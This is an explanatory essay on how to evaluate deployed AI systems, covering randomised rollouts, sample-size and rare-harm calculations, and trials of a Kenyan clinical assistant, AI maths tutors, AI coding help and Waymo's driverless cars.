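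An agency that can't launch everywhere at once can use a staged rollout. It puts its 24 offices in random order and adds four each month, so in the third month 12 offices have the assistant and 12 are still waiting. Every office eventually gets it, which makes the plan easier to defend to staff. But most of the claims with the assistant come from later months, so evaluators have to separate its effect from that of other changes over the six months, such as a simpler form. Managers may also want to start with the most eager offices, whose claims might have sped up anyway.

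Without randomisation, evaluators can still compare the changes in places with and without the system. Suppose the region with the assistant went from 40 days to 33, while a neighbouring region without it went from 41 to 36. The first improved by seven days and the second by five, so the estimated effect is two days and the assistant missed G2. If evaluators had looked only at the first region before and after, they would have attributed all seven days to the assistant.

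This calculation assumes that both regions would have improved equally without the assistant. That assumption fails if only one of them hired caseworkers. It also fails if the agency picked the first region because it had just had an unusually bad month, since the next month would probably have been better anyway. Evaluators can check whether the two regions' settlement times rose and fell together over the previous two years. If they did, the estimate is more believable, though something else could still have changed in one region at the time of the launch.

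### Offering the assistant and using it

Randomisation protects the comparison only if evaluators keep people in their randomly assigned groups. Suppose the assistant has no effect. Half of all claimants are organised, and their claims take 30 days, while the others' take 50. If only the organised claimants use the assistant, their claims settle 20 days sooner than those of people who were offered it but ignored it, and the assistant wrongly appears to work. Comparing everyone who was offered the assistant with everyone who wasn't gives an average of 40 days for both groups, which correctly shows no effect.

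Evaluators call this analysis by assignment, or intention to treat. It measures what the agency gains by offering the assistant, including to people who ignore it, which is the measure G2 requires. A claimant deciding whether to use the assistant needs a different figure, the average gain among people who use it. If the offer speeds up claims by three days on average and 60% of people take it up, users gain an average of 3 / 0.6 = 5 days. This assumes that the offer had no effect on people who ignored it and that nobody in the other group used the assistant. When a product helps but some people don't use it, the figure for users is larger than the figure by assignment, so the product's makers may prefer to quote the figure for users.

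### How many claims G2 needs

A gain of three days is hard to see when claims vary a lot. Suppose settlement times have a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 20 days. The agency wants an 80% chance of detecting a true three-day gain, and accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. A common rule of thumb gives the number of claims:

claims per group ≈ 16 × SD² / gain² = 16 × 20² / 3² ≈ 711

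The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7, rounded up. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Because the formula squares the gain, detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many claims. If half as many people use the assistant, the average gain roughly halves, so the study has to be about four times as big.

Randomising caseworkers raises the number again. Two claims handled by the same caseworker tend to be more alike than two claims picked at random, so the second adds less information. The intra-cluster correlation is the share of the variation in settlement times that comes from differences between caseworkers. If it is 0.05 and each caseworker contributes 20 claims, the agency multiplies the sample by

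1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

and needs about 1,387 claims per group, from about 70 caseworkers. Taking more claims from each caseworker helps only up to a point. With this correlation, the agency needs at least 36 caseworkers per group, however many claims each one handles.

A study of this size can detect a gain but may not show whether the gain reaches three days. The 95% interval would extend about 2.1 days on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of exactly three days would have an interval from 0.9 to 5.1. The agency could then say that the assistant speeds up claims, but not that it saves at least three days. If the true gain is five days and the agency wants an 80% chance that the whole interval lies above three, it needs 1,600 claims per group, even without clustering.

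### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of academic training see patients of every age with almost any complaint. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes for mistakes during the visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) sets out three design aims: the tool should review every visit without waiting for a request, interrupt only when it identifies a material risk, and leave every decision to the clinician. Clinicians had to click a button to use an earlier version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The new version shows a green tick if it finds no concerns, a yellow bell that clinicians can ignore, or a red pop-up that they must acknowledge.

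From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study reports 39,849 visits, although the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

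In the first month, however, treatment errors had fallen by only 4%, with a confidence interval that included zero. Clinicians were leaving many red alerts unresolved. Penda then sped up the software, appointed "peer champions", coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. In the other group, where Penda recorded alerts but did not display them, it stayed near 40%. The main result therefore reflects the combined effect of the tool and the coaching, and a clinic that installed the software without the coaching might see a much smaller benefit.

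The physicians also judged care from notes that the tool had helped to improve. If clinicians in both groups examined a child's chest, but some recorded it only because the tool prompted them, the physicians would rate their care as better when only the record had improved. This could explain part of the 32% fall in history-taking errors, though it is less likely to explain the fall in wrong prescriptions. OpenAI funded the study and its staff helped to analyse it, which made an independent follow-up more valuable.

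That follow-up took place from April to July 2025, and Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients, of whom they analysed 9,347. Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and physicians then decided whether treatment had failed. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew the group assignments. Failure included a return visit for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

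In 2,000 reviewed visits, clinicians with the tool again kept better records, with about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and a similar increase for an appropriate treatment plan. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the difference was not statistically significant.

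### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

An odds ratio of 0.77 means that the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were 23% lower with the tool. But the raw count of failures was slightly higher with the tool (102 among 4,693 patients) than without it (94 among 4,654). NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in failures. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw percentages, from which readers would conclude that failures had risen a little.

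The adjusted figure accounts for each patient's clinic and clinician. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the uneven mix of clinics is a likely cause. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and under 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the others.

An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result. At the first, treatment fails for 4% of patients without the tool and 3% with it. At the second, it fails for 1% without the tool and 0.8% with it. The tool lowers the failure rate at both clinics. But if the group with the tool has 3,000 patients from the first clinic and 1,000 from the second, it has 98 failures. If the group without it has 1,000 from the first and 3,000 from the second, it has 70. The tool looks harmful because more of its patients came from the clinic with the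 higher failure rate.

The adjusted figure, which was the trial's main analysis, deserves more weight. But it depends on a statistical model to correct an imbalance that randomisation didn't prevent, which is another reason for caution about an already uncertain result. Randomising clinicians separately within each clinic, as Penda had done earlier that year, would probably have reduced the imbalance.

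### Which aims AI Consult met

| Aim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Review every visit | The tool ran automatically in the background | Met |
| Interrupt only for a material risk | Physicians rated 92% of 1,000 red-alert outputs as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but some clinicians complained of too many alerts | Partly met |
| Leave decisions to clinicians | Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of those 1,000 cases, partly followed it in 57% and did not follow it in 23% | Met |
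| Reduce errors | Better diagnoses and treatment plans in the records of both studies | Met, judging by the records |
| Reduce treatment failures | Adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08 | Not shown |

Failing to show an effect is not the same as showing that there was none. The interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, which Agweyu and colleagues translate as between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. That would be an odds ratio of about 0.49, which is outside the interval, so the trial gives good evidence against a benefit that large. But it cannot distinguish no reduction from a reduction of a quarter, which would matter to a clinic network with 400,000 visits a year.

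The agency could face the same problem. If the assistant's true gain is 1.5 days, a study with 711 claims per group has only about a 29% chance of producing a statistically significant result. An estimate of 1.5 days would have a confidence interval from −0.6 to 3.6, so the assistant might have no effect or meet G2. In that case, the agency should report that it doesn't know and decide whether a larger study is worth the money.

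### Better records and healthier patients

The error rates help explain why the two Kenyan studies found such different results. Korom and colleagues calculated that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool. Yet treatment failed for only 2% of patients in the later trial, so most of those errors caused no failure that was detected within two weeks. If failures fell in proportion to errors, they would go from 2.0% to about 1.7%. A trial designed to detect a fall to 1% would probably be too small to detect that change.

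Alastair Denniston, who co-authored the trial, says on the University of Birmingham's page that many primary care patients have conditions that get better by themselves, so even much better clinical reasoning may change their outcomes very little. Other features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Clinicians in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could share what they had learned, Penda's standards were already high, and some effects may take longer than 14 days to appear.

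A less favourable explanation is that the tool improved what clinicians wrote more than what they did. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use for fever, incorrect malaria prescriptions or new diagnoses of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they don't settle the matter either. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

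Process measures such as error ratings are still useful, because errors are common enough to count in a few thousand visits and developers can use them to see what to fix. But fewer errors are evidence of a benefit to patients only to the extent that they lead to better health, and the size of that effect has to be estimated from other data. According to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalisation and death would take more than 100,000 patients. Their co-author Bilal Mateen told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000.

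### AI tutors in three settings

Trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 range from a clear gain to a clear loss, partly because they tested different goals in different conditions. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial that randomised 48 maths classrooms in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half of the classrooms used the Gemini tutor in two lessons a week for eight weeks. The teachers set the learning objectives, wrote opening questions, had students work in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. Being assigned to use the tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.49).

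About 69% of the students in the Gemini classrooms completed the requested 12 hours, and the report estimates the effect of completing them at 0.38 standard deviations. That figure is probably too high. It is close to 0.26 divided by 0.69, a calculation that assumes students who fell short of 12 hours gained nothing, even if they did 10. The report also estimates a gain of 0.016 per hour, which comes to only 0.19 over 12 hours.

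Students who were already good at maths gained the most. If the reported trend holds across the whole range, a student one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. The trial enrolled 1,763 students, but the AEA RCT Registry, where the researchers had registered their plans, lists 1,637 at the final test and a balanced panel of 1,423. The missing results would bias the comparison if weaker students were more likely to drop out of one group than the other.

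In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They randomly chose which grades in each school would use Khan Academy's practice exercises in their daily remedial maths sessions, with an AI tutor called Khanmigo available beside each problem. Being assigned to use the exercises raised scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by 0.08 in the second year.

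Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Students have used other programmes even less. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of an AI tutoring programme that students used for an average of about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the expected hour.

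Students used the tutor so little that the trial is a weak test of what it could do for someone who asked it for help. The trial also can't separate the tutor's effect from that of the exercises, since every student in the programme had both. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *AI-Powered Tutoring*, the researchers planned this to make the effect of the whole programme easier to detect. A third group with the exercises but no tutor would have isolated Khanmigo's contribution, but the trial would have needed many more students. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains resemble estimates for Khan Academy without AI. The trial is decent evidence that the programme met its goal of raising scores, but not that the AI tutor helped it do so.

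Students left the remedial sessions as they improved, so the estimated effect of being assigned to the programme includes many who had stopped using it. For a full year of participation, the estimate is 0.14 standard deviations. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, called this the number he wanted to "anchor on". That figure is reasonable for a student who will attend all year, but a district deciding whether to buy the programme should plan around 0.06 to 0.08.

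*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) reports a trial with 30 instructors at a US university. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment that may suggest a reason. High school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it, while a version limited to tutoring-style guidance did not have this effect. It is unclear whether the same thing happened at the university. A benefits agency that sees good results from another agency's assistant should likewise be careful about assuming that its own will do as well.

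### A screening trial that asked a different question

Gommers and colleagues (2026, *The Lancet*) tested AI in breast cancer screening in a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. The cancer news site ecancer reported that interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload. Low use was not a problem because radiologists used the AI as part of reading the images, and patients did not have to choose to consult it.

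Detecting more cancers is a process measure, because some cancers found at screening would never have harmed anyone. The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings is closer to the outcome that matters, since the earlier screening missed many of these cancers. This rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

That result resembles AI Consult's, but Gommers and colleagues had designed a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by no more than a limit set in advance. If the goal is to save radiologists' time without missing more cancers, the confidence interval only has to exclude an unacceptable increase in missed cancers. An agency that wanted the benefits assistant to save money on telephone staff could similarly aim for claims to take no more than one day longer than before. A small study that found no difference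 would not show that the assistant had met this goal.

### What users believe

At the end of Penda's 2025 rollout, 36 of the 57 clinicians who had AI Consult answered a survey. All 36 said AI Consult improved the quality of their care, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. Their answers are consistent with the ratings of their records but can't show whether patients recovered faster. The clinicians who didn't answer may have been less enthusiastic.

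A vivid case can also be persuasive without showing how often a tool helps in this way. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR that an alert about a baby's raised heart rate led her to listen to his heart and hear signs of a defect, which a specialist confirmed. The tool may well have changed that child's life, but the case doesn't show how often alerts distract clinicians from something more important.

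Software developers provide a clearer example of users misjudging a tool. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Experts in economics and machine learning had also expected large time savings.

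The developers listed their tasks before learning whether they could use AI. Earlier studies had often counted lines of code or completed requests, which can rise because AI writes longer code or because developers split their work into smaller pieces. The trial covered only 16 people, working on large, mature projects with early-2025 tools, so the slowdown doesn't apply to developers in general. The finding about beliefs is more widely useful, because even after doing real tasks with and without AI, the developers got the direction of its effect wrong in their final estimates.

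Starting in August 2025, METR tried to update the figure with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI among developers from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less among new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some people.

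Reanalysing the data can't fully correct for the missing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimated a 20% speedup after adjusting for missing tasks and developers, but under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

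People's own estimates have meanwhile grown. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The gap makes sense if people use AI for quick jobs that they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents estimated at least a tenfold gain in value in two or more answers. METR could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

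The agency should still listen to what claimants say about the assistant, because they are the best source on whether it is confusing or rude. But a claimant whose claim settled in 30 days can't know that it would have taken 31 without the assistant, so the agency can't use a satisfaction survey to determine whether it met G2.

### Cost, delay and the people who go without

Experiments can be expensive. Becker and colleagues paid developers $150 an hour for roughly 490 hours, or about $74,000, excluding researchers' salaries. METR expects such trials to become more expensive as tasks come to take longer without AI than with it. Surveys are usually much cheaper, although METR paid about 70% of its respondents an average of $200, almost $49,000 in total. An experiment on the benefits assistant might cost little, since the agency already records when each claim arrives and settles. The agency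 would mainly have to change which claimants see the assistant.

The delay is a more serious objection because AI models change so quickly. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their last patients in July 2025 and published a year later, by which time newer models had overtaken GPT-4o. Google and Fab AI responded by running a shorter trial and letting the model change during it. Students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. This tests the product as schools would use it, but doesn't show how much each model contributed. A trial this short also can't show whether students remember the maths a year later.

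Old results may still be relevant if the model wasn't the main obstacle. In Tennessee, students seldom asked for help. In Kenya, physicians reviewed 1,000 cases and judged clinicians' responses to red alerts unjustified in 72% of them. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) claims that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor". OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the trials offer some support for the claim. A more capable model will not help people who ignore it, although a better-designed product might persuade more of them to use it. Khan Academy has since changed Khanmigo to start automatically during practice, so the Tennessee results may understate the new version's effect.

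The ethical objection is that an experiment withholds something useful from half its participants. In Penda's 2025 rollout, AI Consult also ran silently for clinicians in the comparison group, so that Penda could count the alerts they would have received. One of their patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. The tool had raised several red alerts to examine the heart and lungs more closely, but the clinician couldn't see them.

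In the other group, an infant died after the tool had raised red alerts about breathing and oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw the alerts. We can't tell from the two deaths whether the tool saves lives overall, and before the study nobody knew whether it improved care. It could have made clinicians slower or led them to trust bad advice. Giving an untested tool to every patient would also have been an experiment, but nobody could have learned much from it.

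This reply is strongest when the comparison group still gets the usual care and someone can stop the study. In the later trial, each patient gave consent, and an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 had enrolled and could recommend ending the trial. The reply does not justify ignoring a hidden warning that a patient is in danger. Researchers who run a tool silently on live cases could have a clinician check its most urgent alerts, even though intervening would make the comparison less clean.

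A staged rollout of the benefits assistant avoids much of the ethical objection, because the agency would need months to reach all its offices anyway and a random order is at least as fair as any other. Claimants who are waiting can still use the website and the telephone line, and they may even be better off if the assistant wrongly tells people that they don't qualify. The agency should begin the comparison at launch, because METR's second trial suggests that once people have come to rely on a tool, many of them will refuse to give it up for an experiment.

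## Checking goals about rare harms

A staged rollout can test G2 because the agency has thousands of settlement times to compare. It is of little use for G3, which allows the assistant to disclose another person's records in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations, because most offices would have no disclosures to compare. The agency has to judge G3 from the number of disclosures it found, which may be zero, and the exposure, which is the number of conversations in which the assistant could have disclosed something.

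A clean record means little without a baseline rate of harm for comparison. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had no reported injuries in its first million miles without a human driver, according to Victor, Kusano and colleagues in *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*. But human drivers in Waymo's cities have only about 1.5 police-reported injury crashes per million miles, according to *Rise of the machines*, a study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). At that rate, a fleet of average human drivers would have had about a 22% chance of the same clean record.

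### The rule of three

Suppose every conversation has the same small chance p of a disclosure, and one disclosure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that n conversations are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The agency wants to know how large p could be before a clean record would be a surprise, with a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

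p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a harm occurs in none of n opportunities, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. If the agency has 30,000 conversations without the harm, the true rate could still be 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit. With 300,000, the bound falls to 1 in 100,000, and the record supports G3.

The assistant may still have met the goal if the agency finds one disclosure, but the agency needs more conversations to check. If m is the expected number of disclosures, the chance of finding at most one is (1 + m) × e⁻ᵐ. That equals 5% when m is about 4.74, so the agency needs about 474,000 conversations. The agency also needs more if its monitoring misses some disclosures. If monitoring catches only 60%, 500,000 conversations count as 300,000.

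| Disclosures found | Conversations needed if monitoring catches all | If it catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 791,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 1,049,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 | 1,292,000 |

The agency can estimate the 60%, which is the monitoring's sensitivity, by planting made-up records in test conversations and counting how many the monitoring flags.

Even an assistant that leaks at a third of the permitted rate has a 63% chance of at least one disclosure in 300,000 conversations. Extending the count to 474,000 conversations when that happens would also give a bad assistant a second chance to pass. An assistant exactly at the limit would pass 5% of the time at the first check and about 7.6% of the time with both checks available. The agency should therefore decide before launch when it will count disclosures.

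### When the rule fails

The assumption of independence fails if disclosures come in bursts. A database fault might attach the wrong records to 20 conversations in one afternoon. If such a fault happens once in a million conversations on average, the long-run rate is 2 in 100,000, twice the limit. The agency would still have a 74% chance of seeing no disclosures in 300,000 conversations. If disclosures were independent and occurred at the same rate, the chance would be 0.2%.

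If faults could plausibly come in bursts, the agency should count opportunities for a fault, such as days, instead of conversations. At a million conversations a year, 300,000 conversations take about 110 days. Going 110 days without a fault is compatible with faults on 2.7% of days, or about ten days a year.

The rule also assumes a constant rate of harm. If the assistant gains access to a second database in month four, data from the first three months provide little evidence about harms involving that database. Deliberate attacks violate the assumption more seriously, because someone who finds a trick that works will use it again and tell others. Ordinary conversations, however many, can't put a bound on the rate of harm from attacks, so the agency also has to hire people to attack the assistant.

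### How many miles a low death rate needs

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would need

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour cover about 22 million miles a year, so they would take 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% is much harder. The margin of error on a count of D deaths is about 1.96/√D, so the fleet would need 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

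Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024. Human-driven vehicles on the same cities' streets were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles of driving would lead to 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and to none about a third of the time. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Waymo has since driven far more, but says it still lacks the miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes alone.

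### Waymo's record against human drivers

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, an analysis by Waymo's own researchers (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. According to a Waymo post that Awan (2026) republished, the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted the paper after peer review.

The researchers built the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and miles driven in 2023 in the four counties where Waymo drove most. They used traffic data from the company Inrix to split the miles by hour and day, then weighted human driving to match where and when Waymo's cars drive. The weighting matters because crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to six times the average, and robotaxis often drive late at night. It raised the benchmark by a factor of 1.41 to 1.71. Without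 it, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would have been between 69% and 75% instead of 82%.

| | Scanlon and colleagues | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo's current figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis by | Waymo researchers | IIHS | Waymo |
| Driverless miles | 127 million | 50 million | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Crashes that people would report to police | – | 68% fewer (60% to 75%) | – |
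| Injury crashes | 82% fewer (77% to 88%) | 81% fewer (68% to 89%) | 82% fewer |
| Airbag crashes | 86% fewer (80% to 93%) | – | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 90% fewer (78% to 100%) | – | 95% fewer |

The 95% in the last row comes from about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58.

The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. An earlier peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), sorted crashes at 56.7 million miles into eleven groups, and Waymo still publishes figures by type. Its cars have had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 predicted. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, although that estimate is based on two crashes.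 Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, but the interval for that estimate just includes no difference.

The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues is the best check on Waymo's own work because it used a different method. The researchers read the account of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo instead counts every alleged injury and raises the human figure to account for unreported injury crashes. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for humans, while Teoh and colleagues report 0.28 and 1.49. Yet the reduction is almost the same, so it probably doesn't depend on how either team counted.

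Results for single cities are less certain. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. In Austin they found 3% more, but Waymo had driven just 555,000 miles there and had two crashes. Two crashes in that distance are compatible with any true rate from 0.4 to 13 per million miles, a range that includes the human rate of 3.5.

### Four ways a comparison goes wrong

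Teoh and colleagues needed so much preparation because their data had not been designed for comparing safety. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes four mismatches that arise when people use monitoring data to rank systems, and applies them to two public sources. California's disengagement reports record how often the automation in a test car gives up control or a test driver takes over. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects the federal crash reports under an order it issued, and uses them mainly to find defects.

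| Mismatch | California disengagement reports | Federal crash reports |
|---|---|---|
| The event is not the capability | Cautious test drivers take over more often, so safer testing can produce a worse figure | Operators report a crash whether their car caused it or was standing still |
| The exposure differs | Test miles leave out private roads and other states | Operators need not report miles at all |
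| The conditions differ | One company may test in quiet suburbs and another downtown | Crashes come from different cities, speeds and hours |
| The recording differs | Companies report in different ways, and the state has changed its rules | Two companies may report the same crash, and each writes its own account |

California's motor vehicle department itself says that the disengagement reports aren't meant for comparing companies.

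Federal crash records are harder to use than they might seem. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records describing 977 incidents. They removed about a quarter of the incidents, including ones where a person was driving or the car had run over debris. They judged that people would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. Dividing the raw number of records by miles driven would have made driverless cars look many times more dangerous than they were.

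Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found subtler problems in the same files. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while its former rival Cruise entered a remote operator, so selecting "none" for 2021 to 2024 returns 456 crashes, of which 455 are Waymo's. Towing is also a poor sign of severity, because companies tow any driverless car that can't resume driving itself. In 791 crashes, only the driverless car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. If every tow counts as a severe crash, severe crashes while reversing appear to make up a share ten times as large for automated cars as for human drivers. Counting only the other vehicle's tows leaves no severe reversing crashes for automated cars.

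Some companies publish no mileage, so Jang includes them by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. Single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large. This comparison can't show which cars crash less often, because one type's share also falls when other types become more common.

A rate can be just as misleading if its numerator and denominator cover different things. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, close to a national rate for human drivers of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. But the incidents come from several places and include near misses and software anomalies, while the miles were driven only in California. The paper includes a caution about the comparison.

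### The evaluation contract and the RAVE checklist

Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before using operational data to compare systems. The contract sets out what would have to be true for the data to support the claim being made. In it, evaluators define the capability and show that the event measures it, specify the exposure, describe the conditions to which the claim applies, and document how events get into the records. They also state who has the data, who chose the comparator, and how independent the analysis is.

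Suppose the agency wants to claim that the assistant protects privacy better than the telephone line. It confirms three disclosures in 400,000 chats and receives two complaints about disclosures in 400,000 calls. These counts aren't comparable, because software checks every chat, while the agency learns of a telephone disclosure only if somebody notices and complains. If one in ten telephone disclosures leads to a complaint, there were about 20. A contract would have required the agency to address this difference before publishing the comparison, perhaps by having staff listen to a sample of calls.

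Lin and colleagues propose the contract but don't test it on a real evaluation. Much of it repeats what the agency already settled when it wrote down its goals. Its most useful advice is to record exposure from the first day, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

The RAVE checklist, published in 2025, gives narrower, more practical recommendations for studies that compare driverless cars' crash records with those of human drivers. It recommends using the same definition of a crash for both, matching the geography, road types and operating conditions, and reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one car goes a million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another goes 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both gain 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

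Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A driverless fleet counts its own crashed vehicles, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers look about 75% worse than them.

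Researchers from both Waymo and IIHS helped write the checklist, including two of the three people who wrote the IIHS study. The shared checklist makes the two sets of results easier to compare, but it could also lead both studies to miss the same problems.

### Near misses and minor crashes as proxies

Because severe harms are rare, evaluators would like to count more common events instead. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed that for every major workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. If such a ratio held for driverless cars, halving the number of scrapes would halve the number of deaths, and evaluators could show this with a few million miles of driving.

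Waymo's record gives limited support to using minor crashes as a proxy for serious ones. Teoh and colleagues found 63% fewer crashes without injury and 81% fewer with injury, and Waymo's own figures show a still larger reduction in serious injuries. Minor crashes correctly indicated an improvement and, if anything, understated it. But a good proxy also has to distinguish safer fleets from less safe ones. Testing that would require data from many fleets, to see whether those with fewer minor crashes also have fewer deaths, and only Waymo publishes the necessary mileage. Comparing Waymo's cities doesn't settle the question. The reduction in injury crashes was smallest in Los Angeles, at 65%, yet Waymo had no serious-injury crashes there, which could easily be luck given how few serious crashes there were in total.

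Minor events can be a poor guide to severe ones, mainly because the two often have different causes. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Many of these collisions involve a stationary car, and avoiding them may have little to do with avoiding a pedestrian while driving at 40 mph. A count of minor collisions would hardly have predicted the 2023 accident in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

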